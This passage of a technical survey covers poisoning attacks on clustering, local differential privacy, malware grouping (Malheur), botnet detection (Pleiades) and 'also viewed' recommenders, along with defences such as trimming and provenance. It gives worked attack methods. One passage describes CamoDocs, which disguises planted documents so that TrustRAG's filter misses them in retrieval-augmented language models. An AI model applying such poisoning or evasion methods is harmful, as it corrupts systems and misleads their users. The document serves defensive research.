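None of the four gave satisfactory protection when 10% of users were fake, and some may reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

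Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy*, instead redesigned the reports for users with several items. The collector sends each user a random binary vector. The user's device uses it to combine the items into a single number, clips that number to a narrow range and randomises it. Clipping limits what a fake user can send, and the collector corrects for the bias that clipping causes. They prove that the extra error from any attack is at most proportional to the number of fake users. In their tests, the error grew much more slowly than with earlier methods, even under attacks designed for each method. They estimated only the frequencies of single items, so how well the method protects itemset mining is still unknown.

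*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) also reports accurate and efficient ways to detect poisoning, but for frequency estimates rather than itemsets. Recent attacks also target related tasks, such as ranking estimation (*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, 2025) and counting triangles in networks (*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols*, 2026). Newer attacks on private itemset mining are hard to find, as are any on private k-means.

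A private k-means that estimates centroids from randomised reports would probably have a similar weakness. In one standard method, described by Zhao and colleagues, a user with a value between −1 and 1 reports either (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) or its negative, and the collector averages the reports. For ε = 1, the reports are ±2.16. A fake user can always send +2.16, which pulls the mean as much as a point well outside the permitted range would. Another method adds unbounded noise to the value, so unless the collector clips the reports, a single fake user can move the mean by any amount.

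### Lies and crafted reports

Cheu and colleagues compare crafted reports with lies about the data. If m of n users lie but follow the protocol, they can shift the distribution of items by about m/n under any method, private or not. If they send crafted reports instead, they can shift it by about √d/ε times as much, where d is the number of items and ε is the privacy parameter. The breakdown point for estimating frequencies is therefore roughly ε/√d. Ignoring constant factors, with ε = 1 that is 10% of users for 100 items and 1% for 10,000 items.

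For itemsets, part of the attacker's power exists without randomisation, because an ordinary shopping basket can support ten products at once. When each user has only one item, a report can support ten items only because of the encoding.

If 10% of the baskets in non-randomised data were fake and all contained the same 32 unpopular products, each of those products would have a support of at least 10%. They would push every other product with lower support out of the top 32. So SVIM's collapse at 10% fake users doesn't by itself show a weakness in private mining. Magnification is more likely to matter at 1% or 3%. But the only comparison attack that sent false baskets through the protocol filled them at random, so it doesn't show how much damage well-chosen baskets could do without crafted reports.

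The cryptographic defence, which leaves the attacker only false inputs, considerably reduced the damage to LDPMiner and FIML. This suggests that crafted reports caused much of the damage. But if the checks cover only the randomising, a fake user can still always submit his target instead of picking at random from a padded set. The collector still multiplies by ℓ, so the target gains ℓ on average instead of one. The checks would also have to cover the padding and the random choice to limit him to what he could do with a fake basket in plain data.

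## Have these attacks worked on tools and services in use?

Most attacks so far ran on research data sets, against an algorithm alone. A working tool also has to compute features from real programs or web traffic, may accept data only from certain people, and often passes the clusters to a second program that interprets them. Any of these steps can stop an attack that works against the algorithm alone. Attacks have nevertheless succeeded against AnDarwin, the photo service Face++, a malware tool, a copy of a commercial botnet detector and the recommendation lists of large websites. Researchers carried out nearly all of these attacks themselves.

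### Malheur

Malheur is an open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. Malware authors can easily disguise a program's code, but the disguised versions still do much the same things when they run. An analyst runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing software, and records its system calls (requests to the operating system, for example to open a file). Malheur turns each recording into a vector of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every kind of behaviour that occurs. It rescales each vector to length 1, so that it can compare programs that show many kinds of behaviour with those that show few, then groups the vectors with hierarchical clustering.

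*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) adapted the bridging attack to Malheur. An outsider can get samples into the data because analysts collect malware from public services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file. But the attacker has to upload a program, not a set of feature values, so he needs to find a program whose behaviour produces the features he wants. This is called the inverse feature problem. Malheur's features record whether or not a program does something, so the midpoint between two samples usually contains halfway values that no program can produce.

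The attacker also can't remove behaviours freely, because the malware might stop working, and a simple antivirus check might keep a harmless program out of the collection. The researchers therefore let the attacker only add behaviours to a working sample. To bridge two samples, the attacker copies the one with fewer behaviours and adds some of the other's until the copy is about equally far from both.

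If two samples have a and b behaviours and share c of them, the distance between them in Malheur is

√(2 − 2c/√(ab)).

Suppose two samples have ten behaviours each and share eight. They are 0.63 apart, too far to join at the main test's joining distance of 0.49. If an attacker copies the first sample and adds the second's two unshared behaviours, the copy has twelve behaviours and is 0.42 from each original, close enough to connect them.

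The main test used 3,131 malware samples from the three years up to August 2009. Half were used to set the joining distance, and the attack ran on the other half. Planting 2% more samples, or about 31, reduced the number of clusters from 40 to 5, so each planted sample caused roughly one merge. Planting 5% more put everything in one cluster. Samples with randomly added behaviours did no damage, because each formed a cluster of its own. Using the true malware families to choose each planted sample worked about as well as ignoring them, so the attacker gains little from knowing the families.

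Bridges mostly split clusters in the 2013 tests on single linkage, but here they merged clusters, probably because the joining distance stayed fixed during the attack.

The attack was less effective on 657 samples from five families that were common in 2013. It merged some clusters and then stalled, because the planted samples landed too far from their neighbours to connect them. Biggio and colleagues suggest this happened because the attacker had fewer features to work with, but the difference was small (78 compared with 85). The search method may also have limited the attack, since it looks for one sample at a time to close a gap.

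For example, suppose two samples have ten behaviours each and none in common. A planted sample with all twenty behaviours is at a distance of 0.77 from both, too far to connect them at 0.63, the joining distance for the 2013 malware. Three planted samples could form a chain between them. The first would have all the behaviours of one original and five of the other's, the second would have all twenty, and the third would have all the behaviours of the other original and five of the first's. No step in this chain is longer than 0.61, so a better-planned attack might not have stalled.

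Even the stalled attack did more damage than the paper reports. It changed about 31,000 pairs, or 58% of all pairs among the 329 samples. The distance d between the clusterings before and after the attack reached 250, which the paper reports as 250 changed pairs, but d is the square root of twice the number of changed pairs.

The tests made the attacker's job easier in several ways. He knew all the data and the exact joining distance. Without that distance, he would have to assume a smaller one to be safe and plant more samples. The researchers also chose simple settings for Malheur, recording single system calls rather than sequences, using single linkage and switching off an approximation that speeds up the tool by first reducing the data to a few typical samples. This approximation works somewhat like complete linkage, under which ordinary bridges can't join clusters, so an attacker would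 need a different method when it is on.

Sequences would complicate the inverse feature problem too. If the features are pairs of consecutive calls, inserting a call between two others adds two pairs but may remove one. Biggio and colleagues don't think this would stop a capable malware author, who controls the whole program. But their paper describes altered feature lists and no altered programs run in a sandbox, so it supports this last step of the attack only by argument.

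### Hiding a botnet's domain names

A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by an operator. Many botnets use a domain generation algorithm, which produces new domain names every day. The infected computers look up these names until they find one the operator has registered. Most lookups fail, and Pleiades, a commercially deployed detection system, uses the failures to find botnets. It first groups names that the same computers have looked up. A classifier then uses features of the names in each group, such as their length and mix of letters, to identify known malware families.

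For the 2017 paper *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Nadji and colleagues built their own version of Pleiades and ran it on twelve days of traffic from a large telecommunications company. On an average day, 262,000 computers looked up 1.8 million domain names that did not exist. They compared three ways of grouping the names. Spectral clustering, which the original Pleiades uses, compresses the table of computers and names to its strongest patterns. Community discovery looks for parts of the network of computers and names that have many internal links. Node2vec takes random walks through the same network and gives similar positions to names that occur near the same neighbours.

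In all three methods, a name's position depends on what everyone else looks up. The attacker can't calculate this from his own computers alone, so the researchers tested three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker with minimal knowledge sees only his own infected computers and public information.
- An attacker with moderate knowledge also has traffic from a smaller network. The researchers used a university with 8,782 computers.
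- An attacker with perfect knowledge has the defender's data.

All three know the algorithms and their settings, and can test names on the classifier or a good imitation of it.

In the first attack, targeted noise injection, every infected computer looks up an ordinary-looking decoy each time it looks up one of the botnet's names. The decoys and the real names then have identical patterns of lookups, so a method that groups names by who looked them up can't separate them. The classifier gets a group in which at least half the names look harmless. The table shows the share of groups it assigned to the right malware family when the attacker had minimal knowledge:

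| Grouping method | Before the attack | With decoys | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | 99.6% | 0% | – |
| Community discovery | 80% | 2% | 98% |
| node2vec | 89% | 0.8% | 98% |

More knowledge made little difference, because the attacker already controls everything this attack depends on.

For the last column, Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier on the noisy groups from spectral clustering and tested it on those from the other two methods. The results are better than before the attack, which suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise the decoys. The test used the same botnet names and the same source of decoys as the training, so it gives little evidence of how the classifier would perform if an attacker switched to a new kind of decoy. When the attacker used two decoys per name, retrained classifiers still mislabelled only 7.3% of groups on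 average. But false alarms became more common for most families, rising from 0.32% to 1.64% for Pykspa.

Decoys also add failed lookups, which could expose the infected computers. But about 91% of these computers were already among the top 5% for failed lookups, and the decoys moved them only from the 99.74th to the 99.85th percentile on average. The other 9% rose from about the 70th to the 89th percentile. A defender who flagged the whole top 5% would catch most of the infected computers but would have to investigate about 13,000 computers a day.

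The second attack exploits the compression in spectral clustering. With the usual settings, the method keeps 35 patterns and fails to separate small groups, which end up in one huge cluster with tens of thousands of unrelated names. The attacker therefore makes his group smaller by giving up some names or by having only some of his computers look up each name.

The researchers tested this attack on one botnet with 618 names and ten infected computers. Using 380 names was enough to hide the botnet, and all ten computers could still look up all 380. If the defender kept 200 patterns instead of 35, the attacker had to cut the number of names to 60 and lost 79% of the links between computers and names.

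An attacker with minimal knowledge can't check whether his group is small enough. If he picked the number of names and the number of computers per name at random, he would succeed about 75% of the time against 35 patterns and 25% against 200. An operator who wants to keep his botnet useful would face different odds, because these rates count every combination equally, including those that leave the botnet with hardly any names. An attacker with the university traffic can do better, because every combination that hid the botnet there also hid it in the larger network, where a small group is harder to find among more names.

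Community discovery resisted this attack because it doesn't discard small groups. To evade it, each infected computer would need its own set of names, which would make the botnet very hard to run. But this method produced messier groups even before the attack, as the 80% in the table shows. For node2vec, shorter random walks lowered the attack's success rate from 62% to 51%.

### People who look at the clusters

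No analyst examined the poisoned clusters in the tests on Malheur and Pleiades. A person might notice that a cluster contains unrelated programs, but people can be misled too, so Sabottke and colleagues treated human analysts as a possible target. They compared the strategies and features that their 65 analysts used to discover attacks with those that DBSCAN used, and drew up threat models for both. They also discussed hybrid systems in which people and algorithms make up for each other's weaknesses. Such a system helps only if the analyst and the algorithm rely on different features, because an attacker who disguises the features they share can mislead both.

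### How "also viewed" lists resemble association rules

Many websites show a list headed "People who viewed this also viewed" next to each product or video. The site counts co-visits, which occur when the same person visits two items, for example by watching two videos in one session. On the page for item A, it gives every other item B the score

n_AB / f(n_A, n_B),

where n_AB is the number of co-visits, n_A and n_B are the numbers of visits to each item, and f corrects for popularity. It then lists the items with the highest scores. Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, take two versions of f from publications by Google and Amazon. YouTube used n_A n_B, and Amazon used √(n_A n_B).

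Both scores are based on standard measures from rule mining. YouTube's is the lift of A and B divided by the total number of sessions, if each visit belongs to a different session. On the page for A, n_A is the same for every candidate, so the list ranks items by n_AB/n_B, the confidence of the rule "B implies A". Amazon's score is the geometric mean of the confidences of "A implies B" and "B implies A". In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Yang and colleagues list recommenders based on association rules among those for which researchers have designed special attacks.

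Suppose 10,000 people have watched video A. Video B has 1,000 viewers, 50 of whom also watched A, and video C has 10 viewers, 5 of whom also watched A. YouTube's formula ranks C far above B, because the confidence is 50% for C and 5% for B. Amazon's formula ranks them equally. YouTube's system excluded videos with too few views to keep obscure ones from filling its lists. This limit works like a minimum support, but applies to a single item instead of the pair.

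The lists also differ from association rules in ways that help an attacker. A rule has to reach a fixed confidence, while an item only has to outrank the last item on a list to join it. The lists also have to cover items with few visitors, so they are often based on small counts. Visits are free, whereas a fake order in a shop costs money, at least until the buyer cancels it.

### Fake co-visits on five websites

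Yang, Gong and Ying Cai tested whether automated visits could change such lists. In a promotion attack, the attacker creates co-visits between his own item and other items so that his appears on their lists. In a demotion attack, he pushes a competitor's item off a list by promoting the items ranked below it. This takes more fake visits than promotion because several items have to rise.

Popular pages are more useful to the attacker because more people see their lists, but those lists usually take more co-visits to change. The researchers therefore treated the choice of pages as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker tries to reach as large a share of the site's visitors as possible with a limited number of fake co-visits. On an artificial site with 100,000 items, an attacker who knew all the counts succeeded on every chosen page. An attacker who saw only the lists and had to estimate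 the counts still achieved almost a third as much.

They then tested YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site, they used one computer to promote 20 items and demote 20 others over three weeks. On average, each promoted YouTube video appeared on the lists of more than 200 other videos. On Yelp, where each list has only three entries, the average promoted restaurant appeared on the lists of more than 20 others. The average promoted LinkedIn profile appeared on about 15 more lists.

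The attack changed fewer lists on eBay than on YouTube, and a larger share of attempts failed there. Yang and Gong attribute this to YouTube displaying view counts, which eBay doesn't do. Amazon was harder to measure because it showed "also viewed" lists only for products with few recent sales and switched to lists based on purchases when sales increased. The researchers excluded products that switched. They didn't attack the purchase-based lists, because they would have had to buy the products.

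The pages on which a promoted video appeared had more than 600,000 views in total, according to the paper, but this doesn't mean that 600,000 people saw the video. The total counts past views, the researchers had chosen pages with between 500 and 10,000 views each, and nobody measured how many people clicked. The demotions are harder to interpret than the promotions, since items also drop off such lists for other reasons, especially over three weeks.

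Testing on live services raises ethical questions because it changes what real people see. Yang and Gong kept their attacks small, reported them to the companies and confirmed that their work was exempt from review by an ethics board. For a separate test of YouTube's personal recommendations, they used 25 accounts of their own as victims. They discuss the risks to the companies and to the users who saw the promoted items, but not to the owners of the demoted videos, products and restaurants, who may have lost visitors.

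The researchers also simulated a simple countermeasure in which a site shows view counts only in ranges of 2,000. The attacker then has to guess the exact counts, and the attack loses about 40% of its effect. Sites can also give more weight to visits by registered users, as eBay already seemed to do. Looking for sudden jumps in co-visits might help, but the researchers couldn't test this because they didn't have the times of real visits. *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) points out that most detection methods assume the defender knows certain properties of the attack in advance.

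Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, studied an attacker who tampers with unencrypted web pages on their way to the reader, for example through a public Wi-Fi network. The altered page makes the reader's browser open certain video or product pages in the background. If she is logged in to YouTube, the site counts the visits as hers, so giving more weight to registered users doesn't help. YouTube's own encryption doesn't prevent this either, because the attacker alters a different page.

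Zhang and colleagues tested promotion attacks on the recommender systems of YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao and an Android app market. They found the attacks feasible and "sometimes effective". To protect the public, they used tampered pages only against their own accounts and produced the fake co-visits with a program. So they didn't try the full attack, in which many strangers unknowingly supply the co-visits.

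### Why a rule-based recommender held up

The success of fake co-visits seems to conflict with the 2007 study by Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke, in which a recommender built on Apriori withstood fake profiles much better than one based on nearest neighbours. The minimum support probably explains the difference.

If a nearest-neighbour recommender suggests what the 20 users most similar to you enjoyed, an attacker can control your recommendations by creating 20 fake profiles that resemble you more than any real user does.

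With a minimum support of 10%, an attacker needs 112 fake profiles among 1,000 real ones to create a rule about a product that nobody has rated, and more than 111,000 among a million.

The same threshold prevents the system from recommending anything that few people have rated. An "also viewed" list that used a 10% minimum would be blank on almost every page of a large site. Sites therefore need low thresholds for these lists, which fake visits can reach. The 2007 result is evidence about high thresholds more than about association rules in general. A product that already has nearly enough support needs only a few fake profiles to reach the threshold, whether it is high or low.

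### Attacks by real adversaries

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who chose the target and the settings and knew what to measure. Chen and colleagues also describe malware whose authors appear to have tried to mislead analysts:

- Qakbot checks whether it is running in a sandbox. If so, it generates extra domain names that its operator never uses.
- Pykspa always generates two sets of names that look alike to an analyst, only one of which matters. It looks up both sets along with a list of harmless names.
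- One newly discovered family put the random part of each name in a subdomain, in front of an ordinary-looking domain. The classifier had seen no such names in training and had little confidence in its judgement.

Pykspa's behaviour closely resembles targeted noise injection, but its developers may not have had clustering in mind. Chen and colleagues suggest that the false names might help the malware detect an analyst who answers every lookup. They could also make it more expensive for defenders to take over all the botnet's names. The extra names did not hide Pykspa from Pleiades, since it was one of four known families that the researchers' system identified in the traffic.

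The subdomains caused trouble for the classifier, but the clustering still grouped the names well enough for the researchers to discover the family. They retrained the classifier after twelve days, and it then recognised new variants with high confidence. Chen and colleagues considered such attempts to be in their infancy in 2016 and 2017.

The studies of Malheur, AnDarwin, Face++ and the five websites don't describe attacks by real adversaries. They also don't cover clustering web pages or images to select training data for AI systems, where outsiders create much of the material that developers collect.

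Reports of manipulated recommendations go back at least to 2002, when they concerned Amazon. Such cases are hard to judge from outside. An odd pair of products may appear together because a few pranksters visited both pages on purpose, or because a few ordinary customers did so by chance. Once people hear about the pair, many open both pages out of curiosity, and these genuine co-visits keep the pair on the list. Only the company has the records to find out who made the first visits.

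## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most research on defences concerns clustering algorithms that tolerate bad data, usually accidental outliers rather than planted points. Some of these algorithms have proofs that also hold against a deliberate attacker, but the proofs always rely on an assumption about the attacker or the data, such as a limit on the number of planted points. Without such an assumption, no method that uses only the data can be safe.

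### Trimmed k-means

Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán introduced trimmed k-means in 1997. The analyst chooses the number of clusters k and the share α of records to leave out, but not which records. García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, in *Robustness and Outliers*, give the procedure:

1. Pick k random starting centroids.
2. Find each point's distance to its nearest centroid, and set aside the share α of points with the largest distances.
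3. Assign the other points to their nearest centroids, and move each centroid to the mean of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centroids stop moving. A point set aside in one round can return in the next.
5. Repeat everything from other starting centroids, and keep the result with the lowest sum of squared distances.

Suppose the algorithm has to find two clusters and leave out one point in the earlier example, which has real points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 and a planted point at 100. If the starting centroids are 2 and 10, it sets 100 aside, moves the centroids to 1 and 11, and stops with the two real groups and a sum of squared distances of 4. If they are 12 and 100, the point farthest from its nearest centroid is 0, so the algorithm sets that aside and stops with centroids at 7.2 and 100 and a sum of 110.8. The planted point stays in the clustering whenever it is a starting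 centroid, as it is in 6 of the 21 possible pairs, so step 5 is essential.

A second planted point at 100 defeats the method. If the algorithm leaves out one planted point, the other still takes a centroid, and the real points merge into one cluster with a sum of squared distances of 154. Leaving out the real point at 0 or 12 instead lowers the sum to 110.8, so the algorithm does best by discarding a real record and keeping both planted ones. An analyst who allows for two bad points recovers the real groups.

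Trimming also removes some points that other filters miss. A planted point at 6 lies at the mean of the six real numbers, so a filter that measures distance from the overall mean would score it as the most typical record. Trimmed k-means removes it because it is 5 away from the nearest centroid, while every real point is at most 1 away.

But an attacker who knows α can place fake records just close enough to a group's mean to avoid being trimmed. In the shop whose customers spend about $20 or $80 a month, suppose the analyst leaves out ten records and at least ten real customers are more than $20 from their group's mean. Ten fake accounts that spend $40 then survive the trimming. They raise the lower mean by about $1.80, compared with $2.64 for ten accounts at $49, so trimming reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

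### What trimming throws away

Trimmed k-means always leaves out a fixed share of the data, so it would drop one of the six real numbers even without an attack. A more serious problem is that trimming can remove small groups. García-Escudero and colleagues illustrate TCLUST, a version of trimming for elongated clusters, with six measurements of each of 100 genuine and 100 forged Swiss banknotes. With two clusters and 8% trimming, TCLUST mostly separated the genuine notes from the forged ones and left out 16 notes. Fifteen of these were forgeries of a clearly different type. They were probably made by another forger, so an investigator would want to find them.

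An attacker can deliberately make the algorithm trim a real cluster. According to *Robust Bregman Clustering*, a planted cluster that outweighs a small real one may take its place. Suppose the real data are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 20 and 21, the attacker plants two points at 100, and the analyst looks for three clusters and leaves out two points. The sum of squared distances from the cluster means is 4.5 if the planted points are left out, but 4 if 20 and 21 are left out. The algorithm therefore keeps the planted pair, whose points are closer together than those of the real pair.

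The trimmed share, α, has to be at least the attacker's share of the data but smaller than the share in the smallest group the analyst wants to find. García-Escudero and colleagues report that trimming methods can withstand a share of bad data close to α if the real clusters are well separated, while ordinary k-means can withstand none. They add that no method can be expected to withstand more added points than the smallest cluster contains.

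A wrong k also undermines trimming. Suppose trimmed k-means has to find two clusters among ten points at 0, ten at 9.9 and ten at 20, leaving out one point. It groups the middle points with those at 0. If an attacker adds a single point at 15, the lowest sum of squared distances is 487.0 with the middle points in the left cluster and 483.2 with them in the right, so they move to the right cluster. The algorithm leaves out one of the points at 9.9 instead of the planted point, because 15 is almost exactly at the new centroid.

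### Why a robust centre is not enough

Some methods keep every point but replace the mean with a centre that bad data can hardly move. *A General Theory for Robust Clustering via Trimmed Mean* (2024) attributes the lack of guarantees in standard k-means to its use of the mean, and proposes dropping extreme values when computing each centre. A median also works. The mean of 10, 11, 12 and 100 is 33.25, but the median is 11.5.

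*Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* (2023) proves a fact about ranked lists that explains this stability. Adding ℓ values to a list moves the value at any given rank by at most ℓ places in the original order. The median moves by at most half as many places, because the middle of the list shifts too. Ten fake accounts can therefore move the median spending of 100 customers by at most five places, whatever amounts are entered for them.

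Using a median or medoid as the cluster centre helps only if the planted points share a cluster with real ones. If a distant planted point has a cluster to itself, it is also that cluster's median, and the real groups have already merged. Both k-medoids and k-medians have this problem because they add up distances without capping them. García-Escudero and colleagues note that a tiny amount of bad data has only a limited effect on the centres in k-medoids, but that the method's breakdown point is still zero.

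One remedy is to cap the distance any point can contribute to the total. Noise clustering, which Davé proposed in 1991, does something similar by adding an imaginary centre at the same distance from every point, which collects the outliers. If the cap is 5 and the six real numbers have centres at 1 and 11, the total is 4 plus 5 for each planted point. Moving one centre to 100 leaves three real points at the cap and makes the total 17. Two planted points are therefore too few to move the centre (14 is less than 17), but with three it moves and a real group is treated as noise (19 is more than 17). The defender has to choose a distance instead of α, which is no easier.

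### When does a cluster survive?

The distance d used so far depends mostly on large clusters, so it can miss the loss of a small one. Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, instead asks of each cluster whether it still exists after the attack. He compares the original cluster C with every new cluster D, ignoring the planted points, by the Jaccard index

|C ∩ D| / |C ∪ D|.

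If no new cluster scores above 1/2, C has dissolved. The dissolution point is based on how many added points it takes to dissolve C. If groups of 100 and 10 merge, the larger one survives with a score of 100/110, and the smaller one dissolves with a score of 10/110. If two groups of equal size merge, both score exactly 1/2 and dissolve.

García-Escudero and colleagues summarise the results for well-separated clusters:

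| Method | Robust against dissolution? |
|---|---|
| k-means or k-medoids with fixed k | No |
| Trimmed k-means | Yes |
| Single or complete linkage, cut at a fixed height | Yes |
| Single or complete linkage, cut to a fixed number of clusters | No |
| Gaussian mixture, number of clusters chosen by BIC | Yes |

Single linkage does well here, even though three points can form a bridge, because the cut is at a fixed height. A distant point then forms its own cluster, and a bridge can span only a limited gap. With a cut at 0.3, g planted points can span at most 0.3 × (g + 1), so three points can't join clusters more than 1.2 apart. Hennig calls a method isolation robust if a given number of added points can't bridge arbitrarily large gaps. No method with a fixed k has this property, because k may be wrong for the data. Choosing k by the mean silhouette doesn't provide it either.

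If outliers are scattered in all directions, adding clusters to absorb them may produce a long list of tiny clusters, and the analyst then has to work out which ones matter. Hennig therefore considers it more useful in many applications to label such points as noise.

### Limiting how far out a point can lie

Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013), in *Clustering Oligarchies*, reach a kinder verdict on k-means by assuming that no two points, real or planted, are more than a distance of 1 apart. A set of planted points O is an "oligarchy" if it is small but changes the clustering of the real points Y a great deal. They measure the change by δ, the share of pairs of real points on which the old and new clusterings disagree. For k-means, they prove that

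δ ≤ (8/α²) (1 + 4|O| / (|Y| s²)) + 2kβ².

Here s is the largest distance within a real cluster, β is the share of real points in the largest cluster, and α now measures separation, so that any distance between clusters is more than α times any distance within one. The reasoning is that each planted point can add at most 4 to the sum of squared distances, while each pair of points from different real clusters that is grouped together adds a lot if the clusters are far apart, so a few planted points can't outweigh many such pairs.

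The guarantee is weak because, with k clusters of equal size, the last term of the bound is 2/k. With two clusters, the bound is at least 1 and excludes nothing. With ten, it is at least 0.2. Two completely unrelated ways of sorting the same points into ten equal groups disagree on only about 18% of pairs, so a bound of 0.2 would still allow an attack to replace one with the other. It would exclude a merger of all ten clusters into one, which would change 90% of pairs.

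In the shop example, a simple range check limits distance and makes the number of fake accounts an attacker needs grow with the data. Two groups of 100 customers spend a mean of $20 and $80 a month. Without a limit, one fake account spending $507 a month can merge them. If the shop rejects any amount above $200, the attacker needs 15 accounts at $200, or 143 if each group has 1,000 customers. However, the check also excludes the shop's biggest spenders, who may be a group worth finding.

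The same limit doesn't protect linkage methods that stop at k clusters. Ackerman and colleagues prove that k − 1 planted points can force all the real points into one cluster, regardless of how many real points there are or how well separated their groups are. This applies to single, complete and average linkage, and to any other method that returns a well-separated clustering into k clusters whenever one exists. The attacker creates such a clustering by placing the planted points far from one another and from the real data. *Clustering in the presence of background noise* (2014) describes this as a trade-off between robustness to noise and responsiveness to the structure of the data.

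k-means avoids the problem partly by paying little attention to small groups, which isn't always desirable. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of placing fire stations so that every house is within reach, where a few remote houses should make a big difference.

Random starting centroids preserve the guarantee if the analyst runs k-means often enough and keeps the best result. For 95% certainty, the formula in the paper gives about 75 runs for three equal clusters and about 81,000 for ten. Another common method starts with points that are as far apart as possible, which immediately gives a distant planted point its own centroid. For two groups of 100 whose means are D apart, a single planted point then needs to be only a little more than D from the nearer group to get its own centroid, instead of 7.1 D.

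These results all concern injected data. For altered data, *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proves that an analyst can approximately recover well-separated clusters even if the attacker slightly alters every point. Some error in the centres is unavoidable, but it shrinks to zero as the alterations get smaller.

### Making bridges more expensive

For density clustering, Jiang et al. prove that a simple modification of DBSCAN is robust to contaminated data and consistent, meaning roughly that it finds the right clusters given enough data. They conclude from their experiments that the method "may be relevant in practice".

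Raising DBSCAN's MinPts parameter limits the effect of injected points without changing the algorithm. If the attacker can add at most m points and the analyst sets MinPts to M + m, every core point has at least M real points within the radius, because at most m of its neighbours can be planted. A chain of core points then cannot cross a gap in the real data wider than three times the radius, because it would need a core point in the middle, where there are no real neighbours. If m is 50 and M is 5, MinPts has to be 55, and DBSCAN will treat every genuine cluster with fewer than 55 members as noise unless planted points enlarge it.

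For hierarchical clustering, García-Escudero and colleagues describe a 2010 method by Balcan and Gupta. It groups points that share many neighbours into small "blobs", then merges two clusters if at least half the points in one have a small median distance to the points in the other. Three planted points that form a bridge between clusters of 100 can't change many medians, so they don't cause a merge. The method works only if most points have nearly all their nearest neighbours in their own true cluster. It returns a tree that contains the right clustering, but the analyst still has to find where to cut it.

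### Filtering out suspicious records

An analyst can also remove outliers before running an ordinary algorithm. The best-known rule removes points more than three standard deviations from the mean. On the six numbers and the planted 100, it removes nothing, because the planted point inflates the standard deviation. With seven points, none can be more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would not remove even a point at a million.

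A better rule uses medians. The median of the seven numbers is 10, and the median distance from it is 8. Multiplying this distance by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 11.9. The point at 100 is 7.6 of these units from the median, so the rule removes it. But the rule keeps any point up to about 45.6, and a planted point above 25.1 is enough to merge the two groups under k-means, so the attacker can succeed by planting the point at 30 instead.

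Bridges are even harder to filter out, because their points needn't be extreme in any feature. García-Escudero and colleagues say that the standard robust tools for data with several features can't detect such points. A filter that removes points with few neighbours catches a thin bridge but not a clumped one. Requiring more neighbours also removes small genuine groups, as a high MinPts does.

Filters that look for groups have the opposite weakness, because they can miss planted data that is spread out. TrustRAG, which protects language models that look up documents before they answer, clusters the documents and looks for a tight group of planted ones. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes an attack that spreads out the planted documents to resemble background noise. Against a version of the filter that used DBSCAN, the attack succeeded 37% to 39% of the time at every radius tested. At one radius,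 DBSCAN labelled all the documents as noise, so there was no cluster to remove.

A filter trained on examples of planted points can do better, as Crussell and Kegelmeyer's classifier did for AnDarwin, but only if the attacker's points resemble the examples.

### A planted group can look exactly like a real one

No improvement to the filter can close this gap completely. Two shops can have identical data even though one has 1,000 real customers, 50 of whom form a distinct group, and the other has 950 real customers and 50 fake accounts that a rival registered to copy that group's purchases. Any method that uses only the data must treat both groups the same way, so if it removes the fake group, it also removes the real one. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the probability of catching the fake group equals the probability of raising a false alarm about the real one.

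For a similar reason, Hennig thinks users cannot avoid setting some limits themselves. He finds the smallest valid cluster size one of the easier limits to interpret. *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering* (2023) makes the related point that outliers that form a group are among the hardest to handle.

An antivirus company could ignore clusters with fewer than 20 samples. An attacker would then need at least 20 samples to create a fake malware family, but the company would also miss every real new family until it had collected 20 samples of it. Requiring a minimum number of orders for an association rule has the same drawback, since 102 fake orders for a new product look the same as 102 real ones.

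But the attacker has to produce the copies. Faking 50 realistic customers may cost a rival money, and making 50 working malware samples takes effort. A defence can therefore use facts that are harder to fake than the records.

### Who supplied the records?

Provenance is information about where a record came from, such as the account that submitted it, the time and the device. It lets the analyst test the effect of deleting all of a contributor's records together instead of one at a time. In the example with two planted points at 100, deleting either one left the real groups merged, so testing single records failed. If both came from the same account, deleting everything from that account separates the groups again, and 9 of the 15 pairs of real points no longer share a cluster. Deleting any one of the six real records doesn't change how the other five are grouped.

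The test fails if the attacker uses two accounts, because deleting either one leaves a planted point in place. It can also flag an honest contributor whose unusual but genuine records change the result. Provenance can mislead too. For instance, a tampered web page can make a stranger's browser open product pages, so that the visits come from a real account with an honest owner.

Limiting how much each account can contribute works best against attacks that need many records. It does little against bridges, since three planted points were enough to join two clusters in the earlier example and opening three accounts is usually easy.

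### One basket per account

The effect of such a cap on association rules is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, 400 of 10,000 baskets contained product A and 20 contained both A and B. A rival needed 550 orders to raise the confidence of "A implies B" to 60%. Without a cap, the rival could place them all from one account.

Suppose the shop now keeps one random basket per account, and that its 10,000 baskets came from 4,000 customers who bought about equally often. It is left with 4,000 baskets, of which about 160 contain A and 8 contain both. The rival needs (0.6 × 160 − 8) / 0.4 = 220 orders. The same calculation for the removal of a rule, where 250 baskets contained A and 200 contained both, gives the other two rows:

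| Goal | No cap | One random basket per account |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a rule: confidence of at least 60% | 550 orders, 1 account | 220 orders, 220 accounts |
| Remove a rule: confidence below 60% | 84 orders, 1 account | 34 orders, 34 accounts |
| Remove a rule: support below 1.5% | 3,334 orders, 1 account | 1,334 orders, 1,334 accounts |

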